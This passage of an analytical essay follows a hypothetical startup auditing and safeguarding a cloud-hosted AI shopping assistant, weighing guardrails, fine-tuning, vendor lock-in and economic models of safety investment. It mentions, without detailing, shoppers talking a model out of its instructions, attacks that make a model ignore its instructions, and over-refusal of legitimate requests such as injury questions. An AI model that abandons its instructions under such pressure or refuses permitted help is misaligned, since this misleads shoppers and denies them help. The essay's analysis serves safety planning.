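Fernhill would also have to check that a report covers its model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments mainly of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, and a few of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. A startup that chose a small, cheap model may find no report on it. Evaluators also sometimes test a model before it is finished. OpenAI has supported independent tests on early versions since GPT-4, and the version that later reaches a cloud platform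 may behave differently. The test from Gao and colleagues could help Fernhill check for such differences if the maker published reference answers from the exact version the evaluators had examined.

Readers often have to accept the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk freely and explain which findings depended on the redacted evidence. That is more useful than an unexplained verdict, but Fernhill could not repeat the analysis.

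*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic to act as a check on it. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. But METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer because Anthropic still grants access voluntarily.

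Fernhill can therefore use these reports to decide which makers to trust on questions it cannot investigate. It still needs its own tests for refunds, addresses and heaters, since no evaluator has seen its instructions or its database. If a report covers a kind of failure that Fernhill also tests for in the same model, Fernhill could spend fewer of its six testing days on that failure and more on the rest.

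### Which limits come from switching costs

To separate the two causes, suppose Fernhill could switch clouds and models for free. It could move from Claude to GPT, but it still would not have access to either model's weights or training records. Makers of closed models withhold these from all customers, however easily they can leave, except for any documents the law requires them to supply.

Fernhill would still have little leverage because of its size. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that users often have limited visibility into the companies upstream of them, but that large business customers can have notable influence. At a million prompts a month, Fernhill would spend about $56,000 a year on a closed model. Threatening to take that money elsewhere would hardly persuade Anthropic or OpenAI to open its training records, even if Fernhill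 could switch providers overnight.

Switching costs matter where a rival offers better access. If Fernhill wanted white-box tests, it would have to replace its closed model with an open-weight one, which it could do on its current cloud. The extra assurance would have to be worth more than the combined cost of the usual $250 a month for a change of model, the wages of someone who can do the tests, and running the model.

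| Limit on Fernhill's audit | Would free switching remove it? |
|---|---|
| It cannot see a closed model's weights or training records | No, unless it changes to an open-weight model, which may still come without the records |
| It cannot rule out rare failures with a few hundred questions | No |
| It is too small to negotiate special access | No |
| The provider changes the model without notice | Only if another provider gives better notice |
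| Its past tests are stored in one cloud's tools | Yes |

The last of these is easy to avoid. Fernhill's 250 saved answers, at ten kilobytes each, take up 2.5 megabytes, so it can keep them on a laptop along with its questions and results. A startup that builds its whole testing system from one cloud's tools would have to rebuild it after a move, just when it most needs to compare the old service with the new one.

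Switching costs could also discourage Fernhill from using the access it has, as Burnat and Davidson argue with a formal model. But these costs do not prevent Fernhill from running the tests.

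## What a startup can change in a model it does not own

If its test questions show that the assistant sometimes accepts opened blenders that the shop would refuse, Fernhill could rewrite the model's instructions, change the platform's filter settings, add a check of its own or fine-tune the model. It could also switch to an open-weight model and run that itself.

### Instructions to the model

Fernhill can rewrite the instructions in minutes without anyone's approval. It can tell the model that one shop takes back opened blenders only if the blades are unused, which is far more specific than any general filter. But users can get around instructions more easily than filters, according to *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions*, thenote.app's summary of a Google Cloud post. A persistent shopper might talk the model out of the rule. Instructions can also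 make a model so cautious that it refuses genuine returns.

Fernhill sends its instructions with every prompt, so longer instructions cost more. At the average 2025 price for closed models, adding a hundred tokens to each of a million monthly prompts would cost Fernhill $186 a month. It can move the instructions to another cloud unchanged, though a new model may need different wording.

Instructions help less when the model refuses a request it should answer. For example, a shopper might describe how a heater burned her hand, and the model might decline to discuss the injury. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* traces refusals to the model maker's training and usage policy, and to Bedrock's own protections. The maker can grant exceptions to some of its policy limits but not others. AWS advises customers to check the policies and then test several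 models on their own data. If Fernhill had to change models to avoid a refusal, it would pay the $6,000 switching cost from the earlier example.

### Default filters and who may change them

The three platforms start from very different settings.

| Platform | Filtering at the start | What any customer may change | What is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail until the customer creates and attaches one, though AWS runs its own abuse detection | Every filter in the customer's own guardrail | Disabling safety mechanisms built into Bedrock or its models |
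| Microsoft Foundry (models sold by Azure) | Blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium or high severity, and attempts to bypass the model's rules | The severity thresholds, and whether to detect such attempts | Turning the four harm filters partly or fully off |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Blocks child abuse material and sensitive personal information | Thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, all off by default | Turning off blocking while still receiving the filter's scores |

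The Bedrock restriction comes from AWS's service terms, as ConductAtlas records them. The descriptions of the other settings come from AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Microsoft's *Configure content filters* and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

Microsoft considers requests to turn filters off only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. According to its documentation in December 2025, no one could become a managed customer, so a nine-person startup should expect to keep the filters on for OpenAI's models. Customers can disable filtering themselves for some other models, which they reach through serverless endpoints.

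A startup can tighten a filter without permission on any of the three platforms, but on Foundry the setting is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's configuration guide correctly describes the low threshold as the strictest, because it blocks content of low, medium and high severity, but Microsoft's overview page labels the same setting "least restrictive". A founder who relied on that label could loosen the filter while trying to tighten it, and would find out only by testing.

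Microsoft applies its guardrail system to the models that Azure sells directly. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, so Fernhill should not assume that the default filter checks Claude's answers.

Most of these filters target content such as violence and hate, which has little to do with Fernhill's main worries, like a false promise about a blender. Google's fixed filter for personal information might stop the assistant from revealing a customer's address, but it might also block an answer that correctly repeats a shopper's own details.

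The more relevant filters are optional. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes one that compares an answer with a source document, such as a shop's returns policy, and blocks claims the document does not support. Another checks answers against logical rules the customer writes in ordinary language. Microsoft has a similar source-checking filter, but it is off by default and in preview. Fernhill would have to choose these filters, supply the policies and test the results.

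The platforms also differ in how they update filters. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, partly to counter new kinds of attack, and advises customers to keep testing. Google doesn't update the configurable filter for a model it has already released, but may change it for the next one. Fernhill's weekly test on Bedrock should therefore include the guardrail as well as the model, while on Google Cloud Fernhill can wait to retest the filter until it changes models.

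### Using a cloud's guardrail elsewhere

All three hyperscalers sell guardrail services that also work with models outside their own clouds, so adopting one would add less to Fernhill's dependence than adopting a guardrail that worked only with its seller's models. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) shows how to send any text to a Bedrock guardrail without calling a model on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists OpenAI's models and Gemini among those the guardrail can protect. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* offers Google's service to customers of other clouds. Microsoft's service can check models on Amazon, Google or a company's own machines, according to *Azure AI Content Safety*, part of the documentation for agentgateway, a program that passes requests to models.

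The easiest way to connect a guardrail can restrict it to one family of models. Google can apply Model Armor on its model platform without any change to the customer's code, but only for Gemini. If Fernhill calls Model Armor directly, Google Cloud reports any violations, and Fernhill's own program has to block them. That takes more code, but Fernhill could then replace Gemini with Claude and keep the same guardrail.

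A direct call also lets Fernhill decide what happens when the guardrail breaks down. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that Google's platform can skip the check and continue if Model Armor is unavailable. Fernhill might prefer to hold the answer until the check succeeds, even if the shopper has to wait.

If Fernhill moved from AWS to Azure, it could keep paying AWS for the guardrail alone. Both AWS and Microsoft would then handle its shoppers' messages. Microsoft estimates that its own guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds per check, and a call to AWS would probably take longer.

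A startup that replaced its guardrail would have to set new thresholds, because thresholds for one service do not suit another. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which compared safety filters on Southeast Asian languages, had to convert their results to a common scale. Azure's service gives scores from 0 to 7, and Google's from 0 to 3. If resetting and retesting the thresholds took an engineer four days, leaving would cost another $2,000. Over 24 months, another cloud would have to be worth an extra $83 a month to justify the move.

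Fernhill can reduce that cost by keeping its rules in its own program. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that returns only a score between 0 and 1 for each risk and lets the customer decide what to do. Fernhill's code might send an answer to an employee if the score is above 0.7. If Fernhill switched providers, it could keep the code and would only have to find the right threshold for the new service.

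The bill depends on how much text Fernhill checks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) set the price of content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units. If a unit holds 1,000 characters, checking a million 10,000-character prompts a month would cost $1,500, about a third of what Fernhill pays for a closed model. Checking only the answers, at 500 characters each, would cost $150. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month, so checking the prompts would cost about $250 and checking the answers about $12.

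### How well guardrails work

Most of the recent measurements cover guard models, language models trained to classify text as safe or harmful. Many are open-weight, so a startup can run them on any cloud. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four guard models with general-purpose models doing the same job.

| Model | Safe items it flagged | Harmful items it missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
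| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The two models that rarely flagged safe text missed a third to a half of the harmful text. *TRACE* (2026) found similar trade-offs among 18 guard models. One of the more balanced, PolyGuard-8B, made each kind of mistake on about 9 percent of prompts. The models also handled some ways of disguising a harmful prompt better than others.

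Newer guard models may do better, though the evidence comes from their makers. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its model caught 93.2 percent of harmful responses but only 78.6 percent of harmful requests when its threshold was set to flag no more than 5 percent of safe items. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its guard model flagged 9.8 percent of harmless items, compared with 17.8 to 29.2 percent for three open-weight competitors.

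Even the best of these results would give Fernhill many false alarms. Suppose the assistant writes a million answers a month and one in a thousand contains a false promise. A guardrail that caught 93.2 percent of the false promises and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the good answers would flag 932 false promises and 49,950 good answers. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged answers would contain a false promise. If an employee spent 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 424 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs. If the guardrail blocked them all automatically, about one shopper in twenty would get no useful answer.

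*TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard model adapted to local language use, reports that, in its developers' experience, false alarms make a product more annoying to use and more expensive to maintain. A startup may therefore raise the guard model's threshold for flagging content until the complaints stop, and miss more harm as a result.

A guardrail that Fernhill writes itself can be much narrower. Fernhill's program has already looked up the order and the shop's policy, so it can block any promise of a refund unless the order qualifies. A general guardrail doesn't have that information. Model Armor, for instance, checks each message separately from the rest of the conversation. If a shopper asks whether she can return a blender without an order number and the assistant answers "Yes, that's fine", the answer looks harmless on its own.

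Fernhill needs no approval to write this check and can take it to another cloud, but recognising a promise is hard. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a home-built guardrail that searches for patterns in text. It caught 69 percent of violations, and 73 percent of what it blocked was a violation. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates show what to expect from awkward wording rather than ordinary traffic. For example, a rule that looks for the word "refund" will miss "we'll send your money back".

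### Fine-tuning through the platform

Fine-tuning suits habits that are hard to put into rules, such as recognising when an upset shopper needs to talk to a person. It is a poor way to teach a returns policy, because the shop might change the policy soon afterwards. The platform decides which models customers can fine-tune. Microsoft, for example, has offered fine-tuning for GPT-5 and Mistral's models.

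Training can be very cheap. Metal Toad, an AWS consultancy, put the price of training Amazon's Nova Pro model at $0.008 per 1,000 tokens. At that price, one pass through 300 conversations of 2,500 tokens each would cost Fernhill $6, compared with $1,000 for the engineer's two days. Using a customised Nova model on demand costs the same as using the standard one, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* pricing page.

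*Beyond Training* (2026) cites a study which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the developer does not intend it. After fine-tuning, Fernhill should therefore repeat all six days of safety tests, including questions about behaviour it did not mean to change, at a cost of another $3,000. Upstream providers also keep some checks in place. Microsoft runs its safety evaluation in Foundry, and *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that AWS continues to use to check customised Nova models for misuse.

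Fine-tuning a closed model ties Fernhill to its cloud provider as well as to the model, because Fernhill cannot download the adjusted weights. If it fine-tuned GPT-5 on Foundry and then moved to Bedrock, it would probably have to train and test again even if it kept the same model. A startup that expects to move soon might use instructions and a guardrail instead, even if the model behaves slightly worse, because it can take both to the new provider.

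### Asking for different terms

Fernhill could also ask its cloud provider for something outside the standard service, such as a month's notice before any filter changes. The CMA's *Appendix B* suggests Fernhill would have little success. A few of the large customers the CMA contacted found it hard to negotiate individual terms other than price, because cloud providers often sell standard services under standard contracts.

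The cloud companies mostly agree. One said it would amend contracts to meet customers' regulatory needs, add security commitments or change its liability, but would not negotiate the technical characteristics of its services. Another rarely negotiated them, because it considered this contrary to the nature of a standardised service. A third was willing to consider technical changes if the service allowed them. One company offered more tailored terms to customers it considered strategically important.

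Besides discounts, many large customers negotiated stronger guarantees of availability or reasonable performance levels. A contract can specify these as a percentage of hours or a response time, but it is much harder to specify how often a model may mislead people. The CMA studied cloud services in general and recorded no customer asking for a change in a model's behaviour, so its evidence does not show how a cloud provider would respond to such a request.

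If customers with large budgets struggle, Fernhill can expect to do worse. Some exceptions are also harder for small customers to get, such as Microsoft's approval to turn off filters, or zero retention of prompts to OpenAI's models on Bedrock, which eligible customers can request through their AWS account team. Exceptions may also be temporary. AWS's programme gives eligible companies zero retention for Claude Fable 5 only until the end of 2026.

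A startup too small to negotiate its contract might still get extra terms if regulation requires them. One cloud company told the CMA that customers in highly regulated industries could get additional terms that their rules required. Fernhill sells to online shops, so it can't currently make that argument.

The easiest concession for a small customer to get is a public discount for prepaying or committing to a service for a fixed period. Fernhill could spend the savings on its own guardrail, but the commitment would make leaving more expensive if the cloud's safety tools worsened.

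### Running an open-weight model

With an open-weight model on rented machines, Fernhill could retrain the model, choose its filters and keep the same version for as long as it liked, so it would not have to repeat its tests on a schedule set by a maker retiring the model. Fernhill could also copy the weights, including any fine-tuning, to another cloud, and most of its test results should remain valid if it ran the model with the same settings. High cloud switching costs would then influence its choice of model much less.

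The hosting is expensive for a small company. Metal Toad put Bedrock's charge for running a customer's own model at $0.0785 a minute per unit of capacity. Fernhill receives a question every two or three seconds on average, so the model would have to run continuously. One unit would cost about $3,390 a month, and two about $6,780. In the earlier example, an open model on a service shared with other customers cost Fernhill $575 a month.

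Using an open-weight model through Bedrock's shared service is cheaper and leaves the upkeep to AWS, but it gives Fernhill less control over versions and settings. It can still offer more privacy, because AWS keeps suspicious exchanges with most OpenAI models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. With those models, AWS holds fewer copies of shoppers' messages but also does less checking for misuse.

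If Fernhill runs the model itself, it takes over safety work that an upstream provider would otherwise do. It must add filters, secure the machines, watch for abuse and respond when someone publishes a new way to attack the model. It can rent some of this help, since *Use Guardrails for safeguarding generative AI applications* says AWS's guardrails work with self-hosted models. If Fernhill downloads a guard model instead, it has to watch for and install improved versions itself.

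This work takes time away from testing. Suppose one engineer has five days a month for safety. If hosting and security updates take three of them, two are left for testing. Fernhill could fix more kinds of fault than before but would probably find fewer faults. A company with a dedicated security team might benefit overall, particularly if its assistant had a fault that only retraining could correct.

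Full control also makes it easier to remove protections. Suppose a client shop complains that the assistant keeps refusing to discuss injuries from a heater, and an engineer turns off the filter responsible. That filter also blocked answers that encouraged self-harm. Fernhill would have needed Microsoft's approval to turn it off for an OpenAI model on Foundry, but on the company's own machines, the engineer can do it in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing.

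## How dependence changes the incentive to pay for safety

An engineer who turns off a filter could test the next day whether the assistant has started giving dangerous advice. Fernhill will pay for that test only if it can act on the result. In a formal model that Burnat and Davidson built on this idea, a customer that cannot easily leave gains little from proving a fault, so it puts less effort into finding faults, and its supplier then has less reason to prevent them.

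### How lock-in weakens monitoring

The model has a vendor, which supplies an AI system, and a deployer, which builds that system into a product. Fernhill is a deployer, and its vendor could be either the company that made the AI system or the cloud provider. The regulator makes no choices, and its rules and fines are fixed.

The vendor moves first, choosing how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. Fernhill sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system and, if it does, how closely to monitor it. Harm then occurs or does not. If it occurs and leaves usable evidence, the regulator fines the vendor and Fernhill recovers part of its loss. The two companies' profits are

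vendor's profit = gain from the sale − cost of openness − cost of prevention − fine × q × (p + Δ)

customer's profit = gain from the product − cost of monitoring − loss × q × (1 − p × δ/(1 + s))

where q is the probability of harm and p is the probability that the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence. Independent auditors add Δ to the vendor's risk of a fine. If switching were free, a customer with evidence could recover a share δ of its loss. The switching cost, s, reduces that share to δ/(1 + s), which Burnat and Davidson call effective recourse.

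If a false promise costs Fernhill $1,000 and δ is 1, then with evidence Fernhill recovers $1,000 when s is 0, $500 when s is 1 and $100 when s is 9. But s has no units, and the paper gives no way to convert a $60,000 moving cost into it. The formula is also an assumption. A vendor may well offer less compensation to a customer that cannot leave, but a court hearing a claim for damages would hardly consider how difficult it was to switch.

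When s rises, each proven fault earns Fernhill less while monitoring costs the same, so Fernhill monitors less. Fewer harms then leave usable evidence, so the vendor expects to pay fewer fines and spends less on prevention. Harm becomes more likely, which gives Fernhill some reason to monitor more, but Burnat and Davidson prove that this never fully offsets the original fall in monitoring.

The vendor anticipates a second benefit from prevention. A safer system gives Fernhill less to look for, so Fernhill monitors less, which leaves less evidence against the vendor when something does go wrong.

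Openness does not change with s. Customers in the model adopt any system that meets a minimum standard, such as a required set of documents. The vendor only meets that standard, because further openness would cost money and expose it to more fines. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

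### A worked example

Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with a system that causes harm with probability 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. They set the required openness at 0.2 and the fine, the loss, δ and the cost parameters at 1. The vendor's and customer's choices then solve two equations:

monitoring = (0.6 − prevention) × exp(−0.2 − monitoring) / (1 + s)

prevention = 1 − exp(−0.2 − monitoring) / (1 + monitoring) + Δ

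Prevention stops at 0.6, where no harm remains. The paper gives the results for s = 9, s = 1 and the independent audit. The other two rows follow from the same equations.

| Setting | Monitoring | Prevention | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching impossible | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| s = 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| s = 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Free switching (s = 0) | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
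| s = 1 and a strong independent audit (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Cutting the switching cost s from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring and reduces harm by about 27 percent. Nearly half of the extra prevention occurs because the vendor wants to leave its customer fewer problems to look for.

Adding the audit brings harm to zero, even if s is still 9. In this example, an audit strength of about 0.42 is enough at any switching cost, whereas free switching without an audit leaves harm at 0.21. If these numbers are roughly representative, a regulator would reduce harm more by arranging independent audits than by making it easier to switch.

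Burnat and Davidson consider two other ways to put pressure on the vendor. A rule could require customers to report incidents to the regulator, or make the vendor pay for harm without anyone first having to gather evidence against it. Both increase prevention, as an audit does, but a reporting duty adds little if the regulator receives few usable reports. An audit can similarly fail if the auditor depends on the vendor's goodwill, because the inspection may then produce only another document that satisfies the minimum standard.

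### What the model leaves out

The vendor in this model spends on safety only because of fines. The money Fernhill recovers does not come out of the vendor's profit, and an unsafe vendor loses no customers. If the fine were zero, the vendor would spend nothing on prevention, however easily its customers could switch. The model therefore shows how a customer's monitoring helps a regulator, but it is little use for understanding how customers discipline a vendor by leaving.

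The analysis assumes only one vendor, so customers cannot leave for a competitor. Real customers sometimes switch, as in Taboga's example of Lindy, which left Claude to save money. A vendor that fears losing customers over safety has a reason to prevent harm even without a regulator.

The model also omits Fernhill's main reason for testing. The customer in the model monitors only to recover money, while Fernhill tests its assistant to find false promises and block them with a guardrail. Fernhill gets that benefit whether or not it can leave its provider. A startup that expects to keep the same AI model for years could have more reason to learn its faults. Lock-in would then reduce monitoring by less than in the example, and might increase it.

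Recourse may be weak for reasons other than switching costs. Hopkins and colleagues note that model providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, and face little market pressure to offer more balanced ones. If a contract leaves Fernhill with no right to compensation, δ is close to zero and lowering s makes little difference.

Cloud credits are even less directly related to the switching cost s, which mainly describes how deeply a customer has built a particular AI system into its product through fine-tuning, prompts and tools. For Fernhill, s is closer to the $6,000 cost of replacing its model than to the $60,000 cost of leaving its cloud. If Fernhill can easily replace the model within its cloud, the model's maker faces a low s even though the cloud provider faces a high one. The argument then applies to the cloud provider's own safety work, such as its filters,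 but much less to safety work on the model.

### How researchers could test it

Burnat and Davidson describe their numbers as illustrative and propose three kinds of study. The first would compare vendors' safety work before and after stricter purchasing requirements, in industries that adopt them at different times. The second would follow customers when they change provider, or when a new rule makes systems more compatible, to see whether less lock-in leads to more monitoring and faster repairs. The third would examine whether vendors' reported results move closer to independent ones when outsiders gain new rights to test.

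Researchers could measure lock-in by counting fine-tuned models and tools that work with only one provider. They could measure monitoring by the frequency of tests and spending on outside audits, and prevention by the repairs the vendor makes after incidents. Burnat and Davidson suggest studying this in medical devices, credit scoring and public-sector hiring. They warn that a simple comparison between industries would mislead, because riskier industries may have both stricter rules and more incidents.

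The arrival of OpenAI's models on Bedrock in April 2026 might suit the second kind of study. It made GPT models easier for AWS customers to try, on a date those customers did not choose. If the theory holds, they should have begun testing their existing models more often than Azure customers, who already had access to GPT. To study credits too, a researcher would need startups that received different amounts for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. Microsoft created such a difference when it abruptly cut credits to $5,000 for startups without investors.

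### How a weak rule can make products less safe

A startup and its model's maker both work on the safety of the same product, so each may do less if it expects the other to do more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with an economic model that does not include evidence of harm. The maker brings the technology to some level of safety, and a specialist like Fernhill then raises that level. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies split in proportions they agree on beforehand. Each pays for its own work, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

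In the simplest example, the companies split the revenue evenly. The maker brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49. The product already passes, but the maker can now stop working on safety, because the specialist would rather reach 0.49 alone and keep a tiny profit than withdraw the product. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The maker's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's drops from 0.19 to 0.005.

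This can also happen with an uneven split. In the paper's own calculation, the companies agree on the split that maximizes their combined profit. Safety again ends at 0.49, but the maker takes 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist earns nothing.

With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, by about a quarter in the worst case. A minimum of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety. If rules require both companies to meet a minimum, 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would like to agree to this without a regulator, but the specialist would do less than it promised once the maker had finished its part.

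The specialist is in effect completely locked in because it has no other maker to turn to. If it could switch to a maker that still did its share of the work, the first maker would lose revenue by cutting back. Lower switching costs might therefore prevent the backfiring, although Laufer and colleagues do not test this.

### When customers make up for the maker

The backfiring does not occur in a newer model, from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), in which one provider serves several competing companies. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each customer over the fee. The customers add their own training and compete for sales. Only the customers pay for accidents, but the provider still gains from making its AI model safer because it can charge them more.

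The provider may still invest too little in safety. Suppose a $60,000 safety improvement would save ten customers $10,000 each, or $100,000 in total. If the provider can recover only half of that through higher fees, it loses $10,000 by making the improvement. The customers would gladly cover that loss together, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

The products may be just as safe without the improvement. Customers in this model have a target level of safety, beyond which more training would cost them more than it saved. If the provider does less, the customers make up the difference, and ten companies pay separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. The provider's choice determines the final level of safety only if the provider meets or exceeds the target on its own.

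A rule that sets a minimum below the customers' target therefore changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier result to the way Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. The cost assumption alone explains a good deal of the difference. In the example with an even split, the specialist adds 0.25 however safe the product is when it receives it, because further work quickly becomes expensive. Without a rule, a maker that did less would end up with a less safe product and less revenue. A rule that forces the specialist to fill the gap prevents that loss. In Tsoy's model, every additional training example costs the same, so customers fill the gap even without a rule.

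A large company can probably buy more training examples at a steady price. Fernhill has one engineer with five days a month for safety, and a sixth day would delay the product. Its safety costs therefore rise steeply, as Laufer and colleagues assume developers' costs do. A weak rule on downstream developers is thus more likely to backfire if those developers are small.

Tsoy also considers several providers with a cost of switching between them. A better alternative lets the customer negotiate a lower fee, but the provider invests the same amount in safety. The provider can charge more for a safer model, and lock-in raises its overall fees without raising the extra amount it can charge for an improvement. Burnat and Davidson instead find that lock-in weakens the incentive to prevent failures. Their vendor earns the same from a sale however safe its system is, so its only reward for prevention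 is lower fines. Those fines depend on someone proving a failure, and locked-in customers look for less proof.

Fernhill's vendor is probably in between. Fernhill can count false refund promises fairly well, and could demand a lower price for a model that makes many of them. But it would probably never notice a flaw that reveals an address once in ten million conversations. Lock-in is therefore more likely to weaken a vendor's work on rare failures than on common ones.

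The models give different results on liability for the same reason. In Tsoy's model, shifting part of the existing cost of accidents from customers to the provider has no effect on safety, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. In Burnat and Davidson's model, making the vendor pay directly for harm increases prevention.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads downstream companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), who study product quality in general in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find that the lower prices brought by price competition can leave companies with less reason to pay for fine-tuning. Policies that promoted competition on quality always benefited consumers in their model. A startup that competes mainly on price may therefore neglect safety even if it can switch suppliers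 freely.

Tsoy's main benchmarks also leave out direct harm to consumers. In the earlier example, Fernhill bore only $1,000 of the $8,000 in harm that wrong answers caused each month. Customers who make up for a provider's neglect do so only as far as it suits their own business.

### Why the model's maker might decide better

One investment by the maker can protect every customer. Suppose 1,000 companies like Fernhill use the same model, and someone publishes a new way to trick it into ignoring its instructions. Blocking the attack would take each company a day and cost $500, or $500,000 in total, and some companies would do it badly or not at all. If the maker can train the model to resist the attack at a cost of $200,000, the total cost falls by $300,000, and the training protects even the companies that never heard about the problem.

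The maker can also learn more from experience than Fernhill can. Fernhill handles a million prompts a month, so it would see a failure that occurs once in ten million prompts about once every ten months. A maker with 1,000 customers of that size would have about a hundred examples a month. It could look for the cause in the model's internal workings and training data, which Fernhill cannot see. This advantage is smaller when the cloud does not share customers' prompts with the maker, as with Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock.

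A shared system may also be easier to correct. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that if every employer used the same hiring algorithm, discrimination would be easier to detect and remove, because the results would depend directly on one ranking. When many algorithms interact, it is harder to tell which one caused a bad outcome. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a widely used model gives unsafe advice about heaters can report it to one company instead of a thousand.

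Startups may also have worse incentives than the makers of the models they use. A client shop that complains about refusals can persuade Fernhill to weaken a filter, especially if a competitor has already weakened its own. The maker of a widely used model has a reputation to protect across all its customers. If the maker resists such pressure, Fernhill's dependence on it keeps the assistant safer than it would be if Fernhill could easily switch to a more permissive model.

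These technical advantages are a good reason to have the maker do much of the work, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone how much to do. The maker in Tsoy's model has the same advantages and may still invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit.

### When one flaw reaches every product

Suppose two shops sell the same recalled heater, and a shopper asks both of their assistants whether it is safe. Each assistant wrongly answers yes once in a hundred conversations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will mislead her once in 10,000 conversations. If both use the same model and always make the same mistakes, both will mislead her once in a hundred, so the second opinion no longer protects her even though each assistant is wrong as often as before.

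This kind of reliance on one shared system is called algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can leave everyone worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than each company's alternative. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) attributes this result to correlated errors. For example, an employer gains by adopting the most accurate hiring tool available. But if all employers adopt it, they overlook the same good candidates, and none has independent information that might correct the mistake.

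Raghavan, who helped write the 2021 paper, and Hedden now defend monoculture against several common criticisms. One is that a person the algorithm misjudges will be rejected everywhere. They answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people remain unemployed whichever algorithms employers use. This is a good answer for hiring but not for safety, because the number of accidents is not fixed. A second assistant can correctly warn our shopper about the heater without putting anyone else in danger.

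They also note that the 2021 paper found only a modest loss, and only under particular conditions. Later work by Kleinberg and others shows a further limit on the loss. If companies can choose freely between shared and independent tools, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, because a company that would benefit from different information can get it. Switching costs make this result less reassuring, since a startup that cannot afford to leave the shared tool does not have that choice.

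Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling the objection that when everyone learns from the same results, they may settle on an option that looked good early and never find out that another was better. In their simulations, people choosing between two options identified the better one more often when they were split into groups that did not share results. If every customer-service startup stays with the same model, they may never learn that another one makes fewer false promises.

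Using different models helps only if they fail in different ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that systems built from the same components tend to exclude the same people. More recent studies find similar mistakes even in models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes across three datasets.

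*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely related than those of two weaker models from the same company. Buying from more providers therefore did little to reduce the main shared risk. The study leaves open whether the same pattern occurs outside its simulations.

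Flaws can also spread when developers train one model on another's answers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that weaknesses in a large model may pass unnoticed to every model trained on its answers. If Fernhill switched from a closed model to a cheaper open-weight one, the same attack might still work.

How much these findings should worry us depends partly on what counts as independence, as Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two models each fail on 300 of 10,000 questions. If every question were equally difficult, we would expect independent models to fail together on nine. But if all the failures occur among 1,000 hard questions, where each model fails 30 percent of the time, we would expect 90. A researcher who found 90 shared failures could therefore report either ten times the expected number or exactly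 the expected number. The choice of baseline doesn't change how often a shopper with a hard question would get two wrong answers.

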